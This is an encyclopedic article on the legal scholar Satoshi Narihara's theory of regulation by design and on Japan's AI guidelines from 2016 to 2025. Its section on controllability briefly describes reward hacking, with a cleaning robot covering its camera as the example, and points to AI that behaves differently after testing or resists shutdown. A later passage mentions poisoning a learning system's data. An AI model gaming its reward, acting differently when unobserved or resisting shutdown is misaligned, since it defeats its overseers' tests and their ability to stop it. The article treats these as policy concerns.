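# Satoshi Narihara and Japan's AI guidelines, from the AI network society to the 2025 AI law

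## Narihara's career and his theory of regulation by design

Satoshi Narihara (成原慧, born 1982) is an associate professor at Kyushu University and a scholar of information law, which covers free speech, privacy and data on networks. He mainly studies regulation by design, the way buildings, devices and above all software determine what people can do, with or without a law behind them. From November 2015 to February 2018 he was a senior researcher at the Institute for Information and Communications Policy ("the Institute"), part of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省, "the ministry"). He matters to Japanese AI policy because the Institute served as secretariat for the country's first AI guidelines during that time. In his first year at the Institute, he published a book on who may write rules into technology and on what terms.

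### Career

Narihara studied philosophy at Waseda University in Tokyo from 2001 to 2005, according to the University of Vienna's *Curriculum Vitae* for him. He then took a master's degree and the doctoral course in information law at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies, and taught at the same university as an assistant professor from 2012 to 2015. He moved from the Institute to Kyushu University in March 2018. Kyushu University lists his current research topics as freedom of expression, privacy, and the legal issues of AI and robotics.

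Narihara later worked abroad as a visiting scholar at the Harvard-Yenching Institute, from August 2023 to May 2024, and as a guest professor at the University of Vienna's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. His Harvard-Yenching project was on governing real and virtual worlds together. In an interview for the institute, he said that the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's theory of regulation had drawn him into cyber law, and that he would have wanted to be an architect if he had not gone into academia.

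### Lessig's four forces

Lessig published *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* in 1999. Many people in the 1990s expected a truly free society to develop online, out of reach of the state, according to Nagoya University's *Professor Yoh Matsuo looks beyond legal texts*. Lessig thought this overlooked the software, because whoever writes a network's code decides what its users can do there and can change that decision later.

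He described four forces that regulate conduct. Law works through the threat of state penalties, social norms through a community's informal disapproval, and the market through price. Architecture is the physical or technical design of an environment, which makes some actions possible and others difficult or impossible. Examples include a locked door and software that prevents users from copying a film.

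Law, norms, the market and architecture can each limit the use of a website that offers pirated comics. The state can prosecute the operator under copyright law if it can find him and he is within its reach. Norms may make readers hesitate to use the site if their friends think it cheats the artists. The market draws readers away when a licensed service is cheap and good enough. Architecture limits use when an internet provider sets its equipment to refuse any connection to the site. A reader who types in the address then gets nothing, even if he sees nothing wrong with piracy and does not fear the police.

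The four forces also act on one another, and Narihara used this part of the theory most. For example, a state that cannot catch a website's operator can order internet providers to block the site. Lessig called this indirect regulation, in which law changes the architecture, the market or the norms, and that change then constrains the individual.

In Japan, the secrecy of communications is an obstacle to such orders, as Narihara discussed in a 2018 article on pirate sites. The constitution and the telecommunications law both protect this secrecy, and a provider has to check where its customers' requests are going in order to block an address. In Narihara (2020), *ビッグデータ時代における表現の自由とプライバシーに関する日米欧比較法研究*, the final report on a four-year comparison of Japanese, American and European law, he concluded that the secrecy covers metadata as well as content. It therefore strictly limits blocking by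 government or intermediaries, and so supports free expression online. He accepted that, because the communications industry has become layered and global, the law of secrecy would need revision in some situations to keep protecting speech and privacy effectively.

Narihara reads Lessig as a constitutional theorist more than an internet theorist. In Narihara (2014), *憲法とコンテクスト（２・完）*, the second half of a long study of Lessig's early work, he traced the four forces back to Lessig's writing on how judges should "translate" an old constitution into new circumstances. Those circumstances include more than other laws, so Lessig went on to study norms and architecture. Narihara concluded that if several kinds of regulation overlap, a society has to choose which values they should serve, because no single kind settles that question for the rest.

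### How design restricts people unawares

Narihara worked out his own version of the theory near the end of his doctoral course, in *情報社会における法とアーキテクチャの関係についての試論的考察*, an exploratory article on law and architecture in the information society. The article defines architecture as the environment's constraint on action and sets out how it typically differs from law.

Law mostly punishes after the event, whereas architecture prevents the act or makes it very hard. Law works only on people who know of the penalty and adjust their conduct to it, but architecture stops even people who don't know they are being regulated. Law also needs officials who follow a procedure and use judgement, while architecture enforces itself. Takahashi (2023), in *日本的雇用慣行におけるアーキテクチャ概念の可能性*, applies the second difference outside internet law, to the way Japanese companies hire new graduates.

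Narihara accepted that the contrast between law and design has limits. The legal philosopher Kaoru Ando had objected that law sometimes acts in advance too, since Japanese police may step in to stop a crime before it happens. Narihara agreed, and added that regulation by design does not always prevent an act in advance. Distance makes a journey harder without ruling it out. Some viruses on file-sharing networks expose the private files of people who open an infected download. This penalty comes after the act and deters only those who expect it. A web filter blocks readers in advance but affects a page's author only after the upload. Narihara still centred his analysis on the preventive, automatic kind of regulation because, he argued, it works on everyone alike, whatever their preferences and however rational they are.

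The filter also shows how design can restrict speech without the speaker noticing. An author's page stays online, but readers behind the filter never see it, and neither the author nor the readers need know why. A court case would at least have produced a public argument over whether the page was unlawful. Narihara cites the American lawyer Lee Tien, who argues in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* that such unnoticed restriction is a danger to the concept of law itself, because people ordinarily think about a legal rule when they decide how to act, and other people must decide to enforce it.

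### Companies, states and the constitution

Narihara saw a problem of legitimacy when a company builds a design of this kind for its own reasons, since nobody voted for the rule. The constitutional scholar Kazushi Ogura had replied to Lessig that code hostile to users' interests is unlikely to succeed because users choose among products, and that open, non-profit bodies write many of the internet's important standards. Narihara thought the argument from choice depended on the market. Network effects push users towards a few large services. Users also often cannot see what the code does, in which case their choice does little to legitimise it.

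Narihara still declined to apply the constitution to private code. The American scholar Paul Berman had proposed that courts review such code because it raises important political questions. Narihara replied that, on the prevailing view, constitutional rights protect people from the state, and that Berman's proposal was unlikely to win support as an interpretation of the constitution.

The state can also regulate indirectly, by having a value built into a design. This has a democratic advantage, because a legislature can debate the value first. It also has two weaknesses that Narihara took seriously. The first, which he took from Lessig, is that a government can act through a company, so that citizens meet a technical obstacle without recognising it as public policy and therefore cannot use their votes to correct it. *ネット監視・プライバシー・表現の自由* (Narihara 2016), an essay on internet surveillance,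 discusses cases in which American agencies worked through companies, including Yahoo's scanning of its users' email at the agencies' request.

The other weakness is that statutes are hard to turn into software. Legal norms are often principles, which require a judge to weigh many factors, while programmers normally write rules with fixed conditions and fixed results. A principle such as fair treatment of quotation is difficult to express as such a rule, and if the available technology is crude, the filter will block lawful material as well as unlawful material. Narihara warned that for speech, the effect can be as severe as prior restraint, the suppression of a statement before anyone has heard it. He wanted legislators to study the technology before they passed the law, and a way to inform them of its actual effects afterwards.

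Narihara's test for whether the constitution applies is how far state regulation determines the design. The constitution governs if the state installs the system or orders a private firm to install it. If the state only permits a design, or gives general protection to whatever owners choose to build, a court has to look at how deeply the state is involved in the particular case. Under this test, a statutory order to block the pirate site would be subject to constitutional review, but a provider's own decision to block it would in principle not be. A provider that blocks it at a minister's request falls somewhere between. The test determines only which cases a court may hear, and Narihara said in the same article that constitutional scholarship had not yet settled how strictly a court should examine them.

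### The 2016 book

Narihara (2016) expanded this into a book of about 380 pages, *表現の自由とアーキテクチャ* (*Freedom of Expression and Architecture*), which won an encouragement prize in the Telecom Social Science Award the following year. According to the publisher's broad summary, its thesis is that architecture is forcing a reconsideration of free expression and of the individual autonomy and democracy on which free expression rests.

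In the book's preface (はしがき), Narihara disagreed with other Japanese writers on Lessig, who had tended to stress that architecture was pushing law into the background and that companies such as Google might come to hold more power than states. He thought this picture was too simple, and he did not assume that any cooperation between states and companies would go well. He had also widened his definition of architecture to mean a physical or technical structure that constrains or enables people's actions, so it covered encryption, which protects speech, as well as filtering.

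The chapters move from theory to doctrine to cases. One tests architecture against the usual justifications for free speech (the marketplace of ideas, self-government, individual autonomy) and looks to them for design guidelines. Another follows the case law from older forms of censorship by proxy to regulation through the people who design and run systems. American law on sexual material serves as the prototype for internet regulation. In this field, Congress moved from direct to indirect regulation. The Communications Decency Act threatened to punish those who sent indecent material to minors, and a few years later the Children's Internet Protection Act tied library and school funding to the use of filters. Later chapters deal with copy protection, national security after WikiLeaks and Snowden, and the "right to be forgotten" in search results.

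Constitutional law can therefore place only limited requirements on designers, and it mostly reaches them through the state. Narihara's 2020 research report describes a division of labour between platforms and public bodies that fills part of this gap. When speech and privacy conflict, platforms make the first decision because they design and run the systems. Courts and other public bodies then make a second decision that controls the first, and they ensure that users can object. Narihara asks for transparency, accountability and participation at both stages. This is more workable than constitutional review of all private code, but it depends on users finding out that a decision was made, which architecture tends to hide.

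### Between statute and code

A government can promote a particular design without issuing a binding order, and Japan's AI policy has relied on such methods. Hard law is legislation that imposes legal duties. Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and standards that organisations are expected to follow even though no court enforces them. Under co-regulation, the state sets the aims, and private bodies write and apply the detailed rules. In a multistakeholder process, government, companies, researchers and civil society all take part in making the rules. Narihara's research keywords in KAKEN, the database of publicly funded research in Japan, include both co-regulation and multistakeholder rule-making.

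Japanese legal scholars were already discussing these tools alongside architecture. Matsushima (2015), in *社会規範を設計する法システム*, treated soft law, architecture and nudges as alternatives to traditional hard law for steering conduct. Nagaishi (2019), in *法の執行と正統性*, was more concerned. He argued that international organisations and private bodies can bypass the requirement that government act on the basis of statute when they set standards, so some control over them is unavoidable. Narihara's test for state involvement is hard to apply to guidelines, because they don't require anyone to build anything, yet a company that follows one may be carrying out public policy. Its users may have no way of knowing this.

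### Ohya, and the freedom to disobey

Narihara replied to criticism from Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕), a legal philosopher at Keio University, in a five-page article titled, roughly, "Where is the theory of architecture going? A response to Takehiro Ohya". It appeared in the 2016 volume of the yearbook of Japan's legal philosophers (法哲学年報), published in 2017. Ohya has also followed the making of AI guidelines, and he told Keio University's *Jurisprudence* (2019) that studies in Japan, Europe and the United States would feed into harmonisation at the OECD.

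Narihara and Ohya had much in common from the start. Narihara's doctoral article cites Ohya, alongside Lessig, for two of its main premises: that architecture prevents acts in advance, and that it works on people who do not notice it. They continued to collaborate after their exchange. Both joined a project on AI, justice and freedom that ran from 2019 to 2020, in which Ohya analysed freedom and Narihara analysed autonomy (Usami 2021, *人工知能社会における正義と自由*).

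During that project Narihara published "The freedom not to obey law and the freedom not to obey architecture" in Kyushu University's law journal (法政研究 86-3). He also spoke at the legal philosophers' 2019 meeting on whether such freedoms exist. In earlier work he had explained that the pairing matters because a person can break a law, stand trial and argue that the law is wrong, which has changed some laws, while architecture that works as intended leaves no violation to argue about.

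The research report that lists the 2019 article among its results contains a related idea, which Narihara calls a "right to deconstruction" (脱構築への権利). People increasingly depend on institutions and technical systems to speak and to keep things private, so a right to be left alone by those systems would do little to protect either. Narihara places at the core of free expression and privacy the power to challenge an existing institution or design and demand that someone rebuild it. The idea is attractive but still abstract. Such a right must be enforceable against someone, and under his own constitutional test, users usually could not enforce it against a private platform unless a legislature had first given them a right to object.

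In 2020 he contributed a chapter called "Is architecture still a threat to freedom?" (それでもアーキテクチャは自由への脅威なのか) to a volume on nudges, designs that steer people towards one option and leave the others open. Nudges are hard to fit into a theory that began with locks and filters, because they don't block anything. Usami's project, which Narihara was working on at the time, started from the worry that advertising based on a person's past choices can keep steering them towards more of the same even though other options remain open, and that this doesn't register as a problem if freedom is measured only by counting the available options.

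## The ministry years and the 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers

Narihara had been at the Institute for about five months when Japan first put principles for AI developers before other governments. The G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, handed out a list of eight principles and proposed that the G7 countries develop guidelines from them with the help of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that issues non-binding standards on economic and digital policy. The other countries agreed to take the discussion further. Japan's main contribution to it, the Draft AI R&D Guidelines, appeared on 28 July 2017.

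### From Takamatsu to the final text

The eight principles came from a study group on AI networking, which had published them in an interim report two weeks before the meeting. In October 2016 the study group became the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議, "the Conference"), an expert body that the Institute convened. The Institute's research department was its secretariat. The ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, an early list of members, includes professors of law, economics and engineering, the heads of NTT Data and the AI company Preferred Networks, and the organiser of a group on technology for older people.

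The Conference first met on 31 October 2016, and the secretariat set much of its agenda. In December the secretariat presented the ministry's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理* (2016), an issues paper with eleven headings, from definitions to enforcement. Most of its proposals were phrased as questions. The secretariat revised the paper after members commented, and the Conference invited public comments on the new version from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017. The ministry's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017) prints members' remarks, with their names, beside the secretariat's proposals.

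In March 2017 the ministry held an international forum at the University of Tokyo. The guests included Edward Felten, who had been central to the Obama White House's work on AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on safe AI. The Conference's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), a draft of its 2017 report that gives the organisers' own account of the forum, records broad agreement that a "non-regulatory and non-binding" approach was appropriate.

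The Conference published a full draft in June, took comments until 7 July, and issued the final text three weeks later. The final title kept the word "draft" because the text was Japan's proposal for international talks. Tsuchiya (2018) presented it at the WSIS Forum, a United Nations meeting on the information society, as material for discussion at the G7 and the OECD.

### Narihara's part

Narihara worked at the Institute throughout this process, but the issues papers are credited to the research department, not to individual staff. A footnote in the Conference's 2017 report may refer to him. It mentions an unnamed senior researcher from the department who attended a 2016 workshop in Seattle, organised by the White House and the University of Washington, and presented Japan's work on the guidelines at an informal session. Narihara held that title, but others may have held it too.

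Some of the guidelines' wording resembles Narihara's theory of regulation by design. Developers are to build in security and privacy "by design", and respect for freedom of expression is one of the basic ideals. But the ministry's consultation paper shows that Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, asked for both. A closer parallel is in the secretariat's first issues paper, which lists functions that give users a timely choice, such as default settings and clear options. It calls them nudges, the subject of Narihara's 2020 chapter. The final text lists the functions without using that word. Narihara may have suggested the term, but other Japanese legal scholars were also writing about nudges by then.

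His name does appear on a book from the same year, *AIがつなげる社会* (*AI Networking Society*, 2017), which he edited with Masaki Fukuda and Shuya Hayashi. Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, was a member of the Conference. He had told one of its subcommittees that connected AI systems would need a way to settle how they work together, as well as technical compatibility. The ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) lists Fukuda as a professor at Osaka University and a member of the Conference. Two of the book's three editors were involved in the Conference's work at the time, so it is not an outsider's assessment of the policy.

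Narihara later returned as an outside expert. The ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第21回） AIガバナンス検討会（第17回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2022) lists him as a member of the AI governance study group that meets jointly with the Conference. He was still a member in March 2026, when Ohya was deputy chair, according to the ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026).

### AI networking and the wisdom network society

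By AI networking (AIネットワーク化) the ministry meant that AI systems connect to the internet or other networks, and through them to one another and to other kinds of system. The Conference divided the process into four stages:

1. A single AI system is online but does not cooperate with other AI systems. This was already becoming common in 2017.
2. Several AI systems coordinate with one another over a network.
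3. Networks with sensors and motors link up with human bodies or brains and extend what people can physically do. This stage need not wait for the second.
4. People and AI networks live together, and cooperate in every part of society.

The Conference called the society it hoped for at the fourth stage the "wisdom network society" (智連社会). Earlier visions of an information society and a knowledge society had centred on the circulation of data and knowledge. The Conference used "wisdom" to mean people's ability to draw on data, information and knowledge to work out what kind of society they want and solve the problems in the way. AI networks would let people connect this ability across distances. The fourth stage means only that AI is everywhere and indispensable, whereas a wisdom network society also requires people to remain in charge of it. The Conference set eight ideals for this society,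 including human dignity and individual autonomy, controllability and transparency, and democratic participation in decisions about AI networks.

This vision is too general to settle any design question, but the risk analysis that came with it is more concrete. A fault in a standalone system mostly harms its users and people nearby. Once systems are connected, an attack on one of them, or a defect in it, can stop the whole network from working properly. Opacity also spreads, because if nobody can explain how one system reached its output, nobody can fully explain the systems that act on that output.

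The Conference also expected problems from systems that work as intended. In one of its scenarios, set after a disaster, separate AI systems at first call for help on behalf of victims, search for them with drones and give health advice in shelters. The main danger at this stage is an error within one system, such as wrongly judging that someone does not need rescue. Later the systems are connected and jointly direct the whole relief effort in real time, which could save more people. But a system that pursues the best result for its own users may demand too much and make the overall allocation worse. People who do not use AI may be helped last or not at all.

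The scenarios are illustrations and have no probabilities attached, but they support the Conference's decision to write guidance for countries to share, because a developer cannot deal alone with a failure that starts in someone else's system.

### The nine principles

The Conference's final text of July, *国際的な議論のためのAI開発ガイドライン案* (2017), defines AI software as software that changes its own output or program during use, through learning or similar processes. The Conference defined it this way because such changes can create risks that developers find hard to foresee and contain. The guidelines apply to any AI system that can connect to a network and to everyone who develops one, from individuals to large companies. The Conference exempted research in closed spaces, such as a laboratory or a secure test environment, out of respect for academic freedom and because such research has less effect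 on society.

The first principle is collaboration, which the secretariat added to the eight from Takamatsu. Developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. They should share relevant information, follow international standards, and try to license essential patents on open and fair terms. They should also consider that connecting systems may cause unintended events. The secretariat had weighed putting this principle first, which would show that the guidelines were about networks, against starting with transparency and controllability, which, unlike compatibility, are problems peculiar to AI.

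The second and third principles are transparency and controllability. Transparency concerns systems that may affect people's lives, freedom, privacy or property. Developers should pay attention to whether someone can check the system's inputs and outputs and explain its decisions, as far as is reasonable given the technology and its use. However, according to a footnote, the Conference did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data.

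Safety covers physical harm from machines such as robots. A developer can reduce the danger at its source, for instance by limiting a robot arm's force, or add a protective device such as an automatic brake. If a robot has to decide whose life or property to protect first in an accident, its developer should try to explain the purpose of the design and the reasons for it. Security includes the usual protection of information and resistance to physical attack, accidents and takeover by outsiders. Under the privacy principle, developers should assess the effects on privacy beforehand. Privacy here includes the secrecy of communications, which Narihara was also studying as a limit on website blocking.

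Under the ethics principle, developers should respect human dignity and individual autonomy, taking special care where a system links to the brain or body. They should also try to prevent unfair discrimination caused by prejudice in the training data, as far as the technology allows. Under the user assistance principle, they should provide usable interfaces, timely information and real opportunities to choose. Under the last principle, accountability, they should explain their systems' technical characteristics to users and others concerned, listen to their views, and cooperate with the companies that provide services based on those systems.

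The principles can conflict. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University and a member of the Conference, gave the example of safety and privacy, which conflict when a robot needs to watch people closely to avoid hurting them. The secretariat considered a rule for ranking the principles, but suggested that a general commitment to balance might make one unnecessary. The final text includes this commitment and does not rank the principles. This suits guidelines for every industry, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the developer.

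### Controllability and the loss of control

Under the controllability principle, developers should first try to assess the risk that they will be unable to control a system, using verification, which checks formal consistency, and validation, which checks whether the system is fit for its purpose. The Conference suggested experiments in a laboratory or another closed space before a system goes into practical use. Developers should then pay attention to whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, can effectively supervise the system and intervene. Supervision includes monitoring and warnings, while intervention includes stopping the system, disconnecting it from the network and repairing it.

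A footnote gives two examples of what to look for. One is reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal by acting against its developer's intention. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows no dirt could cover the camera. The other is a system that starts to behave in unintended ways because it kept learning after its release. The Conference cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that was then one of the main technical surveys of such failures. It was early for a government body to put this research into guidance for developers.

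The controllability principle had become weaker by then. In the secretariat's issues paper of 13 December 2016, developers were to "ensure" controllability, and experiments in a closed space would be necessary for any AI whose risk of becoming uncontrollable was high or uncertain. In the final text, developers "pay attention to" controllability, and the experiments are one possible method. The final text also omits a reminder the secretariat had suggested, that developers working in closed spaces should be ready to meet the principles by the time they connect their systems to an outside network.

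The Conference foresaw that defects, attacks, badly specified goals and continued learning could cause a loss of control. It did not discuss a system that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards, or one that resists being switched off. Either would undermine the method it recommended, because tests in a closed space are useful only if the system behaves the same way outside it, and a shutdown procedure must work whatever the system does. The text also gives no criteria for deciding when an AI system is trustworthy enough to supervise another.

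### The dispute over research and regulation

Critics mainly objected that the guidelines would burden research and might later become regulation. The first issues paper gave some grounds for this fear. The secretariat thought it was too early to consider new legal regulation, but it proposed other ways to make the principles effective. The OECD could recommend that governments attach conditions based on the principles when they buy AI or fund research on it. An independent body could certify AI that met the principles. If a certified system caused harm, the law could treat its user as not at fault.

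None of this would have made the principles binding, but companies that wanted public contracts and laboratories that depended on public grants would have had strong reasons to comply. The law on liability would also have pushed customers towards certified products. In Narihara's terms, this is close to indirect regulation through the market.

Members disagreed about how far the guidelines should go. Toshio Iwamoto, the president of NTT Data, thought that if AI networks became part of society's infrastructure, it might be necessary to exclude AI that fell below a certain standard. The economist Toshiya Jitsuzumi wanted a modest text that left the details to later generations, because nobody could foresee how AI would develop. Ohya thought that harm alone was too narrow a ground for regulation, but that nothing would be possible if every kind of displeasure counted.

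Members also disagreed about whether the definition of AI should leave room for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Most thought it should. They argued that AGI's timing was uncertain, that the line between specialised and general AI was hard to draw, and that people would not trust AI if the guidelines ignored their fears. A minority replied that AGI was still far off, and that including it had little benefit and could restrict the freedom of research. The Conference sided with the majority but stated that it mainly had existing, specialised AI in mind. The majority's case has held up better, since a definition limited to the specialised systems of 2017 would soon have needed replacing.

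Reports that Preferred Networks left the Conference over the guidelines are difficult to confirm from the official record. Its president, Toru Nishikawa, is on the early list of members but not on the list of November 2025, and neither list gives a date or reason for his departure. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), addressed to a different government council, the company asked that any discussion of AI specify which systems it concerned, because the content of the debate depends heavily on this. In *AIの法制度について* (2024), it supported non-binding guidelines but opposed early legislation, arguing that if the state imposed strict rules and relaxed them later, companies would already have lost the international competition.

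The Conference responded to the objection partly by revising the guidelines. After the first consultation, it made clear that they were not mandatory standards. The drafts of June and July 2017 do not include the proposals on procurement, research grants, certification and liability. The basic ideals include avoiding an excessive burden on developers and not hindering any particular technology.

The second consultation led to further changes in the preface. In its June 2017 draft, the Conference had already stated that international guidelines should not aim to introduce regulation, and had described the text as non-binding soft law. Its marked-up draft of July 2017 changed the phrase to "non-regulatory and non-binding", both there and in the statement of purpose, and the final text keeps this wording. The nine principles themselves did not change between June and July, so the new wording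 did not reduce what developers were asked to do. The Conference had made a much larger concession before June, when it removed the enforcement proposals.

The statement of purpose in the final version, however, names opacity and loss of control, where the drafts of June and early July refer only to risks from AI systems in general.

The ministry's *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要* (2024), an overview of the plan to merge Japan's AI guidelines, refers to the 2017 document as the "AI Development Guidelines", without the word "draft". By then, the proposal for international discussion had become part of Japan's domestic guidance, though it was still not binding.

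## Soft law from the 2019 guidelines for AI users to the AI law of 2025

The Conference wrote its 2017 draft for developers. In August 2019 it published the AI Utilization Guidelines, which also cover users and suppliers of data and are no more binding than the 2017 draft. According to *AI Utilisation Guidelines* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, the second document was written because a system that keeps learning from the data it receives in use can change its output, and even its own program, after the developer has handed it over. The secretariat had already listed points for users in its 2016 issues paper.

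By then companies also had a practical use for such a text. In March 2019 a government council had published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven broad principles mainly for lawmakers and officials. The council also told developers and businesses to write their own AI principles and follow them. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) presents the new guidelines as a reference for companies doing this. The arrangement resembles co-regulation, but no law required companies to write principles.

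### The ten principles

In the guidelines, "user" includes companies that offer AI services to others, businesses and public bodies that use AI in their own work, and consumers. The Conference asked more of users with more control. A business that uses a service run by someone else need not be as careful as the operator, but it should promptly ask the provider or developer to act when something needs fixing. A consumer who operates an AI system himself may have to be as careful as a developer.

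Six of the ten principles have the same names as principles in the 2017 draft: collaboration, safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability. The Conference adapted them to the use of AI. Under collaboration, users should bear in mind that connecting systems can amplify risks. Safety again concerns physical harm and damage to property. Security also covers weaknesses in trained models, and privacy also covers the personal data that users collect and pass on.

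Transparency now included keeping logs of a system's inputs and outputs, though the Conference still did not ask for algorithms, source code or training data. Accountability became more demanding than in 2017, when it had mostly meant explaining a system's technical characteristics and listening to the people concerned. In 2019 the Conference defined it to include establishing who is responsible for a judgement, explaining the judgement to the person it affects, and paying compensation where necessary.

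Proper utilization, the first principle, is new. Users should try to use AI within a proper scope and divide the work sensibly between people and machines. This includes deciding when a person should intervene, so it covers some of what the 2017 draft put under controllability, which is not one of the ten principles. The change suits users, because most of them cannot redesign a system but can decide which of its judgements someone has to check. For self-driving cars, the Conference wanted those involved to share information about the conditions under which control passes from the AI to a human.

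Data quality is also new, and it follows from the concern about systems that keep learning. Poor data can make a system inaccurate. It can also make the system insecure, because someone who can feed inaccurate or inappropriate data to a learning system can influence its later behavior.

The Conference divided the old ethics principle into two. In the first, on human dignity and individual autonomy, it warned users about AI that manipulates people's decisions or emotions and about prejudice in profiling, the automated inference of a person's traits. The second is fairness, which in 2017 had been only part of the ethics principle. Under it, service providers, business users and data providers should check whether their data are representative and whether the learning algorithm itself introduces discrimination. Fairness has several definitions and criteria, as the Conference acknowledged in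 a footnote. It advised providers to make clear what has to be fair before designing the algorithm to meet that requirement, which leaves the choice of definition to the provider.

The guidelines use mild verbs throughout. Users should "make efforts", "pay attention" or "take into consideration", so a company could do rather little and still say it had followed them.

### A system that predicts crime

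One of the Conference's worked examples is a system that examines images of people and judges whether a crime may take place. Under the fairness principle, the images used as data should be representative, so that the system does not single out people who live in particular areas. Those who label the images should keep their own intentions and impressions out of the labels. The operator should know where the data came from, for transparency, and should respect the privacy of everyone in the pictures. During training, fairness also requires the operator to make sure the computation does not discriminate. When the system is in use, proper utilization calls for human intervention, out of regard for the rights of people its judgements affect.

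In the English overview, this last step protects the "end user", but under the guidelines' own classification a passer-by in front of the camera is a third party, someone whose interests are affected by other people's AI. He may never learn that a system has judged him. Narihara had worried about this kind of unnoticed control since his doctoral work. The example also starts with data collection, so nobody has to ask whether a police force or a shop should run such a system at all.

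The Conference acknowledged that the principles can conflict, and several conflicts arise here. Representative data require images of more people, which increases the risk to privacy. Removing bias from the algorithm or making the model explainable may reduce accuracy, and explainability also costs money. Keeping more logs makes errors easier to trace but gives the operator more sensitive data to protect. The guidelines call for a balance of benefits and risks, which the operator has to work out.

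On 22 May 2019, three months before the guidelines appeared, the OECD's 36 members and six partner countries adopted five AI principles. These cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Japan had been asking for such international guidelines since Takamatsu. The OECD text is more general than the Japanese one, which assigns each point to a phase of use, from building the model to running it. The Conference thought that countries were reaching agreement on principles and that discussion would now turn to applying them.

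### Narihara after the ministry

Narihara had left the Institute eighteen months before the AI Utilization Guidelines came out, so his time as an official overlapped with only the early part of the work on them. He continued to write and speak about the subject, including in English, giving talks on Japanese AI rule-making between 2018 and 2021 and publishing the article "AI Networking and its Governance: Autonomy, Complexity and Meta-Design" in 2020. Its title combines the ministry's term for connected AI with the design vocabulary of his own theory.

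His research on law and architecture gives reasons both to favour soft law and to doubt it. He wanted legislators to study a technology before regulating it and to examine the effects of their rules afterwards. Guidelines suit this approach because a ministry can revise them without going to parliament. He also wanted the people affected to take part in design decisions, which favours a multistakeholder process.

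But Narihara thought citizens could not correct a public policy hidden in a company's product. His clearest demand for binding rules is that courts and other public bodies should be able to overrule a platform's decisions on speech and privacy. On this reading, the first decision can be left to companies and guidelines, but it should not be final. He made this argument about online speech, so it is an inference that he would say the same of AI in general.

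Narihara made broadly similar remarks as a member of the ministry's AI governance study group. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had taken the view that a company might break existing law by selling or using a racially biased algorithm. According to the ministry's minutes, Narihara asked in April 2022 how likely the FTC was to enforce this and whether companies were already regulating themselves in anticipation. A lawyer in the group replied that the FTC had required a Californian face-recognition company to delete data and algorithms. The lawyer added that self-regulation was clearly advancing, but that companies had state privacy laws in mind as well as the FTC. The exchange concerned self-regulation backed by an enforceable statute, although Narihara did not propose that Japan copy the American arrangement.

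He spoke at more length on 7 March 2025, according to the ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第30回）AIガバナンス検討会（第26回）合同会議 議事概要* (2025). The group was discussing a list of AI risks for companies. The list put biased output under technical risks and discrimination in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, under social risks. Narihara accepted the use of both categories because what counts as discrimination depends largely on social context. But he thought triage was too specific an example and asked for wording that would include other kinds of selection in medicine and education.

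He also doubted how far a private company could deal with society-wide problems, such as unemployment caused by AI or effects on democracy, and asked the secretariat to separate these from risks that a company can handle. Such problems seriously limit what guidelines for business can achieve, since an employer that can check its hiring software for bias still can't do much about the total number of jobs. An official answered that the ministry would have to try dividing the risks between companies and public bodies before it knew whether the division worked. Narihara did not say whether the larger problems called for legislation, and the minutes contain no comment from him on the AI bill, which other members discussed at the same meeting.

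### One document for business

By the time of that meeting, the 2017 and 2019 guidelines no longer existed as separate policies. Members of the Conference and the study group had criticised both in the 2022 review. Jitsuzumi, the economist who had earlier asked for a modest text, said the guidelines were broad because they treated AI as something special. People now often used AI without knowing it. He wanted fewer principles, limited to what made AI different from older technology, and more attention to how companies could apply them. He also pointed out that guidelines tended to stay unchanged for two or three years, which was too long.

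Fukuda, who had edited *AI Networking Society* with Narihara, thought the 2017 text had largely served its historical purpose now that the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had their own frameworks. A participant standing in for an absent member said that a company that buys a model from outside cannot be transparent about it unless the supplier discloses what data it used, the model's test results and its limits.

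Iino (2024) recounts in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* that the government's AI Strategy Council called in May 2023 for "guardrails" alongside the promotion of AI. The ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry ("the economy ministry") then merged their guidelines. According to their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), they combined the documents of 2017 and 2019 with the economy ministry's governance guidelines of 2022. They took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

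The merged text addresses developers, providers and business users. It takes a risk-based approach, so a company should do more where harm is more likely or more severe. The two ministries call it a "living document" that they will revise with the help of many stakeholders. Version 1.01 followed in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025. Nagano (2025), in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, a presentation from the economy ministry, puts the pace at about one or two updates a year, with no fixed schedule. This partly answers Jitsuzumi's complaint about speed.

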